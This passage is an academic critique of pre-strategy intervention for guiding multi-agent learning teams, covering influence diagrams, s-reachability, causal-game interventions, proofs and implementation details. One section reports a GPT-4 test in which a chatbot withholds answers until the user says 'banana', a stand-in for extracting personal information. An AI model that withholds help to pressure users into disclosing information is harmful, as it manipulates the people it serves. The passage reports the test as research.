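They did not test whether more comparisons would restore the advantage, and ordinary MARL also gets harder as teams grow. Theory gives a rough idea of how many more might be necessary. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* proves an upper bound on the error that, with no corrupted data, is proportional to *n*/√*m* for *n* agents and *m* comparisons. If the team doubles, keeping that bound constant takes four times as many comparisons. The result assumes data covering all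 kinds of joint behaviour, which is rarely available.

Unilateral coverage requires data on far fewer joint actions. In a one-move game with ten agents and four actions each, an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations make up 31 joint actions out of more than a million. This number grows linearly with the number of agents, but collecting the right data requires knowing which equilibrium to cover.

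Guiding a single agent would therefore save little effort when one instruction suits the whole team. If a person must otherwise judge each agent separately, guiding only one would reduce the number of judgements but not necessarily the time spent watching, because the person still has to see how the teammates respond.

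## Influence diagrams and what they show about guidance

Guiding one agent saves effort only if the others adjust to it, so the guide has to know whose decisions depend on whose. Liu and colleagues analyze these dependencies with multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. Koller and Milch proposed MAIDs as a way to find equilibria in large games in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001, and a 2003 journal article of the same title). Liu and colleagues use the diagrams to argue that guiding one agent makes a team's problem easier for independent learners. Their argument depends on which arrows the diagram contains, and it doesn't seem to hold for a typical team with a shared reward.

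### Alice, Bob and the tree

Koller and Milch explain MAIDs with a dispute between neighbours. Alice may build a patio, which would be worth more with a view of the ocean, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. Events unfold as follows:

1. Alice decides whether to poison the tree, which takes some effort.
2. The tree may become sick. Bob can see whether it is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it.
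3. Bob decides whether to pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die over the winter.
4. Alice decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a doctor came, but she can't observe the tree's health.
5. The tree lives or dies.

The diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, here Sick and Dead, are events that no agent controls. Decision nodes are the agents' choices, which are Poison and Patio for Alice and Doctor for Bob. Utility nodes are the numbers each agent wants to maximise. Alice's are the effort of poisoning and the value of the patio, and Bob's are the doctor's fee and the value of the tree.

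An arrow into a chance or utility node means the node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means the agent has that information when it decides. For example, there is an arrow from Sick to Doctor but none from Poison to Doctor, so the agent deciding at Doctor knows the value of Sick but not of Poison. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow may leave a utility node.

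A decision rule gives the probability that the agent chooses each option, given each set of things it might know at that point. For example, "call the doctor if the tree is sick" is a rule for Doctor. An agent's rules for all its decisions make up its strategy, which corresponds to a policy in MARL. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utilities. A Nash equilibrium has the same meaning as before, with strategies in place of policies.

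### Which rules an agent needs to know

Alice has to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree before she can decide whether to poison it. Koller and Milch say that her decision, Poison, strategically relies on his, Doctor. In general, decision D relies on decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule for D suboptimal.

They give a test for this, called s-reachability, that needs only the diagram:

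1. Add a new parent to D′, which represents the choice of rule there.
2. Mark D and everything its agent knows at that point as observed.
3. Look for an active path from the new parent to one of that agent's utilities that D can affect.

If there is such a path, D′ is s-reachable from D. A path may follow arrows in either direction, and it is active if it meets two conditions:

- Wherever two arrows on the path point at the same node, the agent has observed that node or something it affects.
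- The agent has observed no other node on the path.

The first condition is needed because observing an effect links its possible causes. If the ground is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

The table applies the test to each pair of decisions in the example.

| Decision | Does it rely on... | Answer | Path from the new parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Doctor | Yes | → Doctor → Dead → value of patio |
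| Poison | Patio | Yes | → Patio → value of patio |
| Patio | Doctor | Yes | → Doctor ← Sick → Dead → value of patio |
| Patio | Poison | No | Blocked at Poison, which Alice remembers |
| Doctor | Poison | No | Blocked at Sick, which Bob observes |
| Doctor | Patio | No | The patio affects none of Bob's utilities |

The third row is the least obvious. Alice knows whether the doctor came, but she needs to know Bob's rule to judge from that whether the tree is sick. A visit is evidence of sickness if Bob calls a doctor only for sick trees, but not if he has one come every autumn.

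Liu and colleagues retell this example and describe both Poison and Doctor as s-reachable for Patio, because Alice must consider whether she has poisoned the tree. This confuses her action with the rule that led to it. Alice needs to know whether she poisoned the tree, but she remembers that, so knowing the rule adds nothing. Koller and Milch prove that an agent with perfect recall, which never forgets its earlier actions and observations, never relies on its own earlier decisions.

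The relevance graph contains only the decisions, with an arrow from D′ to D whenever D′ is s-reachable from D. Here the arrows run from Doctor to Patio, from Doctor to Poison, and from Patio to Poison. The arrows in Koller and Milch's 2001 paper point the opposite way, which doesn't affect whether they form a cycle.

If the test finds no active path, D does not rely on D′ in any game with that diagram. If it finds one, D relies on D′ in at least one such game, but perhaps not in the game at hand, because the test does not take into account the actual payoffs and probabilities. The definitions are still used, for example in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which applies them to a simpler class of models.

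### Solving decisions in order

If the relevance graph has no cycles, a solver can choose the rules one at a time, starting with a decision that relies on no others. In the example, the order is Doctor, Patio, Poison. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

- A poisoned tree becomes sick 80 percent of the time, and an unpoisoned tree 10 percent of the time.
- A sick tree dies 90 percent of the time without a doctor and 30 percent with one. A healthy tree survives.
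- A living tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor costs him 3.
- The patio is worth 10 to Alice if the tree dies and −2 if it lives. Poisoning the tree costs her 1.

If the tree is sick, Bob expects 7 − 3 = 4 with a doctor and 1 without. If it is healthy, he expects 7 with a doctor and 10 without. He therefore calls the doctor only if the tree is sick.

If the doctor came, Alice infers that the tree is sick and has a 30 percent chance of dying. Building the patio is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so she builds it. If no doctor came, the tree must be healthy, and she doesn't build.

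Alice poisons the tree because doing so is worth 0.8 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.28, while leaving it alone is worth 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16.

If Bob instead never called a doctor, a poisoned tree would die 72 percent of the time, and building would be worth 6.64 to Alice, so she would build after seeing no doctor. Alice makes opposite decisions after the same observation depending on Bob's rule, so Doctor has to come before Patio in the order.

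This procedure is a form of backward induction, the standard method for games in which everyone sees every move. Koller and Milch generalise it to graphs with cycles:

1. Group the decisions so that two decisions are in the same group if each relies on the other, directly or through a chain of other decisions. These groups are called maximal strongly connected components.
2. Put the groups in order, so that each comes after the groups it relies on.
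3. For each group in turn, keep the rules already chosen and find an equilibrium among the group's own decisions.

The combined rules provably form a Nash equilibrium if every agent has perfect recall. A graph without cycles is the special case in which each group contains a single decision.

Cycles are common. In the simplest case, two agents move at the same time and each one's utility depends on both moves, as in the warehouse game. Each decision then relies on the other, so a solver has to find the two rules together. Koller and Milch also give a game with simultaneous moves and no cycle, in which the second agent's move doesn't affect the first agent's utility.

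A cycle can remain even when one agent sees the other's move. In Koller and Milch's card game, one agent looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees the bet but not the card. The second agent needs the first agent's rule to infer anything about the card from the bet, and the first needs the second's rule to predict its response.

A hint in Hanabi has the same structure. The player who receives it can't see the cards it describes, so they need to know the hinter's rule for choosing hints. The best hint depends in turn on how the receiver will act on it, and a convention fixes both players' rules together.

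Solving a game one group of decisions at a time can save a lot of computation. In Koller and Milch's road example, agents own plots on both sides of a road that builders extend from north to south. Each agent sees what stands immediately to the north before deciding what to build, and its payoff depends on its neighbours to the north, to the south and across the road. Decisions across the road from each other form a cycle, so the algorithm solves the game one pair at a time. In the three-pair version in the 2021 paper *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, it solves the southernmost pair first.

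With only four plots, the ordinary payoff table for this game would have more than 10²⁷ entries. The algorithm solved a game with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes.

### Interventions that other agents can respond to

A guide who changes one agent's behaviour wants to know what the rest of the team will do. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, extend MAIDs to such questions. In their causal games, arrows represent cause and effect, and an intervention is a change from outside the game. They distinguish two kinds:

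- A **pre-policy** intervention happens before the agents choose their policies. The analyst changes the game first and then finds its equilibria, so the agents can respond.
- A **post-policy** intervention happens after they have chosen. The analyst finds the equilibria first and then makes the change, so the agents keep their old policies.

Hammond and colleagues add a node to the diagram for each decision rule to distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes a rule node, which other agents' rules may depend on. A post-policy intervention changes only the action the rule produces.

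One example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. The firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, but a hard worker loses 1 by going to university and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

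Suppose hard workers and lazy workers are equally common. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. An outside party then makes the hard workers go to university and the lazy ones stay away. The payoffs depend on whether the firm can respond.

| | Firm keeps its old rule | Firm responds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard worker | 4 | 4 |
| Lazy worker | 5 | 0 |
| Firm, on average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

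A firm that knows of the change hires only graduates. Otherwise it keeps hiring everyone, and the degrees make no difference to its decisions.

Targeted intervention needs the kind of response in the second column. In the warehouse example, both companies have settled on Speed and a guide switches A to Space. If B keeps its old policy, A gets 3 and B gets 6, but if B responds, both get 9. Liu and colleagues borrow the pre-policy intervention from Hammond and colleagues and rename it "pre-strategy intervention". In MARL, though, nobody tells B about the change before B chooses a policy, so B has to discover it while learning.

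The other agents may also differ in what they know. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows an intervention to be visible to only some agents. Suppose three cars all keep right, and the team scores one point for each pair on the same side. A guide then moves the first car to the left. If only the second driver knows this, the third car stays on the right, so the second car matches exactly one other car on either side and its driver has no reason to switch. If the second and third drivers both know, each does at least as well by going left whatever the other does, and does better if there is any chance that the other goes left too.

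An intervention can also leave a game with several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer questions about interventions by giving one result for each equilibrium, or by asking whether something holds in all of them. A guide who wants a particular convention needs it to hold in every equilibrium the team might reach.

### The three arrangements as diagrams

Liu and colleagues draw self-organisation, global guidance and targeted intervention as multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) with two agents, *h* and *a*. A chance node Z represents the guiding signal. Under targeted intervention, Z leads to an extra decision, the pre-decision, whose output becomes an input to *h*'s decision.

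| Arrangement | Role of Z | Relevance graph, according to Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organisation | A pattern in one agent's behaviour that affects the other's utility | Has a cycle |
| Global guidance | An outside signal that informs both agents' decisions and usually affects their utilities | No cycle, and possibly no arrows |
| Targeted intervention | An outside signal that reaches *h* through the pre-decision | No cycle |

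Influence diagrams show each arrangement for single-round games and for games over time, with simultaneous and sequential moves. The diagrams for games over time repeat the same structure at each timestep. They also add a state, which the actions help determine, and a team utility for the shared reward.

Liu and colleagues then liken independent learning to solving a graph without cycles one decision at a time, and CTDE to solving the decisions in a cycle together. On this view, a self-organising team needs CTDE, while guiding even one agent makes independent learning more workable.

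The comparison with CTDE is loose, because Koller and Milch's algorithm uses a game solver that finds an equilibrium for each group of decisions, while some CTDE methods can miss equilibria. In the climbing game, for example, QMIX's closest fit to the payoffs ranks (c, c) highest, although (c, c) is not an equilibrium.

### Testing the claim that one guided agent removes the cycle

We can check the claim by applying the s-reachability test to the payoffs that Liu and colleagues specify. Under targeted intervention, every agent receives the task utility, and the targeted agent also receives the secondary utility. Suppose the targeted agent *h* and its teammate *a* move at the same time, and the task utility depends on both actions.

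- **Does *a* rely on *h*?** The path from the new parent runs through *h*'s action to the task utility. Only observing *h*'s action could block it, and *a* does not observe that action. So *a* relies on *h*.
- **Does *h* rely on *a*?** The path runs through *a*'s action to the task utility, and *h* does not observe that action. So *h* relies on *a*.

The relevance graph therefore has a cycle. The guiding signal, the pre-decision and the secondary utility do not remove it, because none of them lies on either path or lets an agent see the other's action. Giving the signal to both agents does not remove it either, so the same objection applies to global guidance.

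Liu and colleagues' graphs could still be right if one of these dependencies were absent from the diagram. If *h* had only the secondary goal as its utility, it could choose its rule without knowing *a*'s, but Liu and colleagues also give *h* the task utility. The dependencies would also disappear if the reward were a sum of separate contributions from each agent, but then the agents would have nothing to coordinate.

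The diagrams over time obscure this because they have arrows from each agent's individual utility to the team utility, although Liu and colleagues define a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) as one in which a utility node can't be a parent of another node. If the individual utilities are drawn as chance nodes instead, the team utility still depends on both actions, and both agents aim to maximise it.

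Fixing the targeted agent's rule removes the cycle. That agent's decision becomes a chance node with known probabilities, leaving only the teammate's decision. This is a pre-policy intervention in the full sense. Liu and colleagues' training method is different because the targeted agent's policy and the guiding input keep changing together.

A large enough bonus can have nearly the same effect as a fixed rule. In the warehouse, if B chooses Space with probability *p* and A receives a bonus β for Space, A's gain from Space is

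5p − 2 + β.

With β = 3, this is positive for every *p*, so A no longer needs to know B's rule. A solver can fix A at Space and then find B's best response. With β = 1, A prefers Space only if *p* exceeds 0.2, and (Speed, Speed) is still an equilibrium. The MAID and its s-reachability graph are the same in both cases because the test doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, so the graph doesn't show how strong the guidance has to be.

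The game of matching symbols is closer to the problem that Liu and colleagues want to solve, because both conventions achieve the maximum task return. The team scores 1 if both agents send the same symbol, and the targeted agent also gets β for sending 0. If both are sending 1, the targeted agent would lose the team score of 1 by switching alone and gain only β, so both sending 1 remains an equilibrium unless β is greater than 1. Liu and colleagues say that maximising each agent's own utility leads to the preferred equilibrium, but with β = 0.5, each agent can also be maximising its own utility, given the other's choice, when both send 1.

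Sequential moves make a much larger difference. If the targeted agent goes first and its teammate sees the symbol, the teammate's best rule is to copy the symbol. The teammate doesn't need to know the first agent's rule, so the graph has no cycle even without guidance. Backward induction then gives the first agent a reward of 1 for either symbol, so any positive bonus is enough to make it choose 0. This is the clearest case in which guiding one agent works as well as guiding both.

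Hanabi also has sequential moves, but it is more like the card game than this one. A bonus for giving a hint doesn't let the receiver see their own cards, so the receiver still needs to know the hinter's rule for choosing hints. The hinter still earns the shared score in addition to the bonus, so they also need to know the receiver's rule for acting on hints.

The pre-decision can create another cycle. Suppose the guiding signal varies and affects the targeted agent's utility, but reaches the agent only through the pre-decision. The agent's best decision then depends on how the pre-decision encodes the signal, and the best encoding depends on how the agent will interpret it. In Liu and colleagues' diagrams of their implementation, the agent also receives the signal directly, which avoids this cycle.

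### Cycles over time and in larger teams

When a game lasts for several timesteps, what the agents observe determines how far a cycle extends. If every agent sees the full state, a decision relies on current and later decisions but not on earlier ones, because the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Cycles then stay within single timesteps, like those Liu and colleagues describe, and a solver can work backwards from the end of the game.

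If agents see only part of the state, they may need to know the decision rules a teammate followed earlier to infer what they can't see. The teammate's earlier decisions, in turn, depend on how the agents will act later. Cycles in the relevance graph can then connect decisions across the whole episode, so a solver might have to solve them all together. In these games, which include Hanabi, the graph does much less to simplify the problem.

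Adding agents creates further cycles. If *n* agents move at the same time and the task utility depends on all their actions, every decision relies on every other, which gives n(n − 1) arrows. Fixing one agent's rule leaves (n − 1)(n − 2) arrows. With three agents, this reduces the number from six to two, and the remaining two form a cycle between the unguided agents. One of Liu and colleagues' test environments has three agents that move simultaneously, so a two-agent diagram omits this remaining cycle.

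A cycle among the unguided agents can keep a team in an old convention. Suppose four cars keep right, and the team again scores a point for each pair on the same side. If a guide makes one car keep left, the score falls from 6 to 3. If a second car then moved left alone, it would match one car instead of two, and the score would fall to 2. So none of the three unguided cars has a reason to switch alone, although the team would score 6 if they all did.

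The number of rules a guide must fix depends on which agents affect one another. Suppose a warehouse has one central robot and several others, and each term in the reward depends on the central robot and one other. Fixing the central robot's rule removes every cycle of dependence, because the remaining robots don't affect one another's terms. If six robots instead stand in a ring and each interacts with its two neighbours, the guide must fix at least three rules. In general, the fixed agents in a one-round game with simultaneous moves must form a vertex cover, which means that at least one agent in every interacting pair has a fixed rule. If every agent interacts with every other, the guide must fix the rules of all but one.

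Guidance can succeed even when this condition is not met, because agents in a cycle may still learn to follow the guided agent. The condition only identifies when a solver can choose the remaining rules separately.

Liu and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem in a footnote, where they suggest that the targeted agent could update its policy on its own and the others could then update theirs together under centralised training. This would let the unguided agents solve their cycle jointly, and alternating the updates would keep the targeted agent's policy fixed while they respond to it. In the example with four cars, centralised training could find that all three unguided cars should move left. However, Liu and colleagues leave this method to future work, and it requires access to every agent's training even though only one receives the guidance.

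### Acyclic graphs and learning

Even a correct graph without cycles describes only how to solve a game whose rules and payoffs are known. Liu and colleagues call this property "solvability" and suggest that it should also improve independent learning. They present their experiments as confirmation, but higher scores could have other causes. They also acknowledge that their approach assumes a complete or accurate model of the game's structure.

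A cycle in the relevance graph doesn't necessarily prevent learning. The warehouse's graph has one, but ordinary independent learners that start at even odds should still reach (9, 9).

Learning can also fail without a cycle. Suppose the row agent in the climbing game moves first and the column agent sees its choice. The column agent's best reply is to match that choice, which gives a reward of 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c. The row agent should therefore choose a, by backward induction.

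Independent learners face a harder problem because they start without good replies. While the column agent still acts at random, the row agent learns to prefer action c, for the same reason as in the original game. If the row agent then stops exploring, the column agent never gets enough practice to learn the correct reply to action a. The team can then end up with 5 instead of 11, as it can when the moves are simultaneous.

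Training the agents in the order of the relevance graph would avoid this. The row agent would first choose at random while the column agent learned its best reply to every action. The row agent would then learn against those fixed replies and choose action a.

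## How one agent is guided in pre-strategy intervention

The simplest way to guide a team through one agent is to fix that agent's policy and let the others respond. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to AI systems that interact with people. Pre-strategy intervention (PSI), which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, keeps most of the earlier theory but lets the targeted agent choose its own actions. The guide instead gives that agent an extra input and an extra reward.

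### Fixing one agent's policy

The 2024 paper starts with a robot and a person who share the housework. The robot can cook or help with the trash, and the person can work on the trash or call in outside help. The first number in each cell is the robot's payoff.

| | Person works on the trash | Person calls outside help |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot helps with the trash** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Robot cooks** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

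The pair can settle on either of two equilibria. Working together is worth 2 to each, and working apart is worth 1 to each. If the guide fixes the robot's policy at helping, the person earns 2 by working on the trash and only 1 by calling for help, so the person joins in.

Liu and colleagues call the fixed policy a pre-policy. Their algorithm searches for a good one by repeating three steps:

1. It draws a candidate policy for the guided agent from an adjustable distribution.
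2. It estimates the probability of the desired outcome once the other agents have responded to that policy.
3. It adjusts the distribution so that it produces policies with a higher probability of the desired outcome.

The second step requires agents that have already learned how to respond to each candidate, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The search can also stall. If the robot helps with probability *q*, the person joins in only when *q* is above one half. The chance of working together is *q* above that threshold and zero below it, so a search that tries only values below one half gets no indication that higher ones would be better.

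Fixing a policy can also destroy equilibria. In another of the paper's examples, a judge gives two players 3 points each if they make the same choice in rock-paper-scissors, so every matching pair of choices is an equilibrium. If an intervention makes the judge restore the usual rules, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player can always do better by switching.

### Tests in a gridworld and in conversation

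The gridworld test is an illustration with no measured results. A blue agent tries to reach a green square in as few steps as possible, and two other agents act as movable barriers. The guide sends one barrier to block the way to the bottom-right square, so the blue agent heads for the top-right square instead. The barriers always score zero, so the guided barrier loses nothing by following the guidance, but in a cooperative team the targeted agent may lose reward until its teammates adapt.

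The other two tests used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In the first, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price in the game's currency, ZUP. The buyer's pre-policy was to name a price and refuse to change it. That price started at 50 ZUP, and after each negotiation another GPT-4 prompt raised or lowered it by 1 or 3. Over five adjustments, the average deal price across five runs came close to 40 ZUP, the product's cost. Without a pre-policy, the average was about 46 ZUP.

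The buyer's firmness probably explains most of this gain. A seller who believes the buyer will never move does better by accepting any price above cost than by losing the sale. A person could have written the same rule by hand. The buyer and seller also have conflicting interests in this test, since every ZUP the buyer saves is one the seller loses.

In the second test, a chatbot tries to get a user to say "banana", as a harmless stand-in for extracting personal information. It often withholds its answer until the user complies. The pre-policy is an opening message that promises the word later if the chatbot first answers properly. GPT-4 rated how informative the answers were on a scale from 1 to 10.

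| Topic | No pre-policy | Written by a person | Learned by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Cooking | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Fitness | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Pet care | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Average | 4.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The paper reports an average of 7.42 for the human-written message, but the message's four scores average 7.68. The learned message made a large difference in science and fitness, where the chatbot had otherwise refused to answer, and almost none in cooking and pet care. The ratings do not measure whether the message protected the user's secret. As in the negotiation, the other party responded to a statement in its input, and its model did not change. Neither test shows whether a teammate would learn by trial and error to follow a guided agent.

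### The added decision

PSI is meant for teammates that do learn. Liu and colleagues use "pre-policy" here for the rule that governs the pre-decision, which the guide adds before the targeted agent's own decision, and not for a fixed policy. At each timestep:

1. The pre-policy receives what the targeted agent observes and a guidance signal, which represents the secondary goal.
2. It produces a guiding input, called the pre-strategy. In the formal definition, the pre-policy gives a probability distribution over possible pre-strategies.
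3. The targeted agent chooses an action from its own observations and the guiding input.
4. The other agents act without any guiding input. They can adapt only by learning from what the targeted agent does.

Because the targeted agent keeps its own policy, it can learn to ignore the guiding input. Liu and colleagues suggest that, in the warehouse game, a guiding input could raise company A's estimate of the value of Space. If both companies have settled on Speed, the input has to raise that estimate by more than 2, the same threshold as for a bonus. But as long as B stays with Speed, each attempt at Space earns A a reward of only 3, and ordinary learning lowers the estimate again. The input alone works only if B switches before A learns to discount it. A secondary reward for choosing Space gives A a lasting reason to keep choosing it.

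The guide also has to decide which agent to target. Liu and colleagues choose one by hand and leave a systematic method for future work. They suggest it could use empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have.

### Raising the chance of a desired total

The targeted agent's goal combines the task utility with the secondary utility:

U_tot = U_task + U_sec.

Let *u*\* be the total that the guide wants. Liu and colleagues define the causal effect of an intervention as the change it makes to the probability of reaching *u*\*. Their equation 2, written with sums instead of integrals, is:

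effect = Σ P(U_tot = u\* | σ) P_after(σ) − Σ P(U_tot = u\* | σ) P_before(σ).

σ is an equilibrium, and P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the team ends up in σ without and with the intervention, respectively. The first sum covers the smaller set of equilibria that remain after the intervention, which must include the preferred one. The second sum covers all equilibria of the original game.

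In the symbol-matching game, a match earns 1. Suppose the guide places an extra value of 0.5 on the symbol 0, so the desired total is 1.5. If unguided teams settle on 0 in half of training runs and on 1 in the other half, their probability of reaching 1.5 is 50 percent. If guidance raises that probability to 80 percent, the causal effect is 0.3, out of a possible 0.5.

The second sum does not depend on the guidance, so maximising the effect only requires maximising the first. For a pre-strategy *g*, equation 3 rewrites it as:

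P(U_tot = u\* | do(g)) = Σ P(U_tot = u\* | σ) P(σ | do(g)).

The "do" marks a change imposed from outside. The sum now covers every joint policy, not just equilibria. The factor P(σ | do(g)) is the probability that the team adopts the joint policy σ when the guide uses *g*. It captures the teammates' entire response, which is the main uncertainty in guiding only one agent. The 2024 method estimated this response using agents that had already learned it. In PSI, all the agents learn at the same time, and the theory does not model how their learning proceeds.

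In practice, PSI trains the agents to increase their expected reward rather than this probability, and the two objectives can favour different pre-strategies. Suppose one pre-strategy gives a total of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 9. If *u*\* is 10, equation 3 favours the first, but the second has the higher expected reward. The objectives agree when every outcome gives either *u*\* or one fixed lower total, as in the example with symbols if the agents always match. They may not agree in Hanabi, where the highest possible total depends on the order of the deck.

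### What the existence proof establishes

Liu and colleagues list among their contributions a proof that PSI can reach the combined goal. The result in question, Proposition 3.4, is much weaker. It has two parts:

- At least one intervention does not lower the probability of *u*\*.
- Some intervention makes the causal effect as large as possible.

The first part is true because the guide can do nothing. An empty intervention leaves the probability unchanged.

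The second part needs two assumptions. The set of possible pre-strategies must be compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its own limits. The probability of *u*\*, written f(g), must also be upper semicontinuous. This means that it may jump up at a point, but it may not suddenly fall below the values leading to that point. The proof then runs as follows:

1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so f has a least upper bound, γ. The paper derives an upper bound from compactness instead, which is correct but unnecessary.
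2. There is a sequence of pre-strategies for which f gets closer and closer to γ.
3. Because the set is compact, part of that sequence approaches some pre-strategy *g*\* that belongs to the set.
4. By upper semicontinuity, f(g\*) is at least γ. It cannot be higher, so it equals γ and *g*\* is a maximum.

The defence of the second assumption is unconvincing. Liu and colleagues point out that if one player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock slightly less than a third of the time, the opponent's probability of choosing paper falls to 0. This shows that responses can jump, but not that they always jump in the permitted direction. If the player chooses rock slightly more than a third of the time, the opponent should always choose paper. So if the opponent mixes evenly when the player does, the probability of paper is one third at the even mix but 1 arbitrarily close to it, which violates upper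 semicontinuity.

The assumption can fail in a way that leaves no best intervention. Suppose the guide in the household example wants the person to work on the trash while the robot cooks. The person works only if the robot helps more than half the time. A robot that helps 51 percent of the time achieves the guide's aim 49 percent of the time, and this success rate rises as the robot's help falls toward 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, the person is indifferent, and if they then call for outside help, the guide fails completely. Any policy that works can therefore be improved slightly. This is a small problem in practice, because the guide can get as close to the limit as it likes.

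The proposition leaves open whether an intervention can have any effect, since the greatest possible effect may be zero. In the example of four cars that keep right, no unguided driver gains by being the only one to follow the guided car. If each driver changes sides only for an immediate gain, the chance of everyone keeping left is zero with or without the guidance, so doing nothing counts as a maximum-effect intervention.

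A positive effect also doesn't mean that the team reaches the preferred equilibrium. Liu and colleagues concede that an intervention that leads directly to it is often hard to find, so they settle for a smaller set of equilibria that includes it. The team can still end up at another equilibrium in that set.

Training may not find a maximum even when one exists. In the household example, a maximum exists at *q* = 1, but a search confined to values below one half gets no learning signal. The 2024 paper contains nearly the same proposition and proof for its fixed policies, so the result does not depend on PSI's added decision or on its training method.

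### The networks inside the targeted agent

PSI extends an ordinary learning agent with two extra networks. At each timestep, the targeted agent's observation goes through three networks in parallel:

1. The standard network, which the agent would have without PSI, processes the observation.
2. A graph network treats features of the observation as nodes. It uses connections that a designer has specified or that it learns, and updates each feature using the features connected to it. It then averages the results into a single list of numbers, called an embedding.
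3. The pre-policy network receives the observation and the secondary reward from the previous timestep. It produces the guiding input, which is also an embedding. With independent Q-learning in the landmark task, this contains 16 or 32 numbers, depending on the secondary goal.

The agent joins the three outputs end to end and feeds them into the last part of its network, which estimates the value of each action. Training adjusts all these parts together to increase the sum of the task reward and the secondary reward. Each agent has its own parameters, so training the targeted agent's networks does not directly change its teammates' networks.

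The secondary reward therefore reinforces compliance, and its latest value also serves as the guidance signal. That signal measures how well the agent has just complied, not what it should do next. In the landmark task, the secondary reward is minus the distance to a chosen landmark, so a signal of −3 means that the agent was three units away. The agent's observation already includes the landmarks, so the signal adds little new information. For the 5 Save in Hanabi, the signal is either 0 or −1, and a 0 can mean that the agent complied or that the convention did not apply. The agent therefore has to work out what to do mostly by learning which actions earn the secondary reward.

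With policy-based algorithms such as IPPO and MAPPO, the agent may not use the guiding input when choosing actions. Liu and colleagues describe feeding the input to the critic, which does not choose actions. If only the critic receives it, the input can influence the policy only through training. The influence diagram, however, has an arrow from the pre-decision to the agent's decision.

The graph network is also only loosely related to the theory. A relevance graph connects decisions, while the graph network connects features of one agent's observation, such as the positions of other agents and landmarks. When the network learns the connections itself, it keeps those that help the agent earn reward, and they don't have to match the relevance graph.

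### Who receives the secondary reward

Whether PSI guides only one agent depends on whose reward includes the secondary goal, and the paper describes this in two ways. In Appendix G, which defines the game, the targeted agent maximises task utility plus secondary utility, while its teammates maximise task utility alone. Appendix H.1, on implementation, describes a combined reward that "guides the learning of the entire system" and compares it to the shared team reward in earlier work.

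The two descriptions are compatible if "the entire system" means only the networks inside the targeted agent. With independent Q-learning, this is easy to arrange, because each agent learns from its own reward. It is harder with value factorisation. Take VDN with a targeted agent *h* and a teammate *a*, so that Q_tot = Q_h + Q_a. If the shared reward is the task reward *r* plus the secondary reward *b*, training reduces the square of the error

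r + b + γ max Q′_tot − Q_tot,

where Q′_tot is the team value at the next timestep and γ discounts it. A change in Q_a affects this error exactly as much as an equal change in Q_h does. The teammate's network therefore learns from the secondary reward too. If the shared reward leaves out *b*, the teammate learns only from the task, but so does the targeted agent. To train only the targeted agent on *b*, the algorithm would need a separate value estimate for the secondary reward, and the paper does not describe one. QMIX has the same problem, because it also trains every agent's network on one team value.

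In a single-move game where the secondary reward depends only on which symbol the targeted agent sends, sharing that reward would not change the teammate's best choice, because a teammate choosing at the same moment cannot affect the reward. But over several moves, the teammate can help the targeted agent earn it. In the landmark task, for example, the teammate can move out of the way so that the targeted agent reaches its landmark sooner. A teammate trained on the task reward alone would do this only if it helped the team cover the landmarks.

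Under the paper's definitions, a team is under global guidance if every agent maximises task utility plus secondary utility, even if only one agent has the extra networks. The paper does not make clear what reward the teammates received under VDN, QMIX or MAPPO. Liu and colleagues have released their code, which anyone relying on those results should check. Results with independent learners are easier to interpret as targeted intervention, provided that each teammate's reward left out the secondary goal.

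### When the secondary goal fits the task

Liu and colleagues assume that the secondary goal does not conflict with the task and that the preferred equilibrium ties for the best task utility. Under these assumptions, guidance does not reduce task utility. If some joint policy achieves both the highest task utility and the highest secondary utility, then any joint policy with the highest total must also achieve both, because neither utility can exceed its maximum to make up for a shortfall in the other.

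The goals in the experiments may not meet these conditions exactly. Suppose three landmarks stand in a line at positions 0, 5 and 10, and one agent starts at each, so the team should stay where it is. If the targeted agent starts at 10 but earns its secondary reward for approaching the landmark at 0, it has to cross the whole line, and its teammates have to move to cover the other two. Across random starting positions, a team that always sends one agent to the same landmark will do somewhat worse than a team that can choose, as long as the task reward depends on how quickly the agents get into place. The paper also tests a more natural goal, sending the targeted agent to the landmark farthest from its teammates.

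The 5 Save has a similar problem. While a teammate holds a 5 that no hint has marked, the targeted agent loses a point for any hint that does not mark such a 5, even if the 5 is the teammate's newest card and in no danger under the H-Group's rules. A hint that lets the teammate play a useful card immediately may be better for the score but still incur the penalty.

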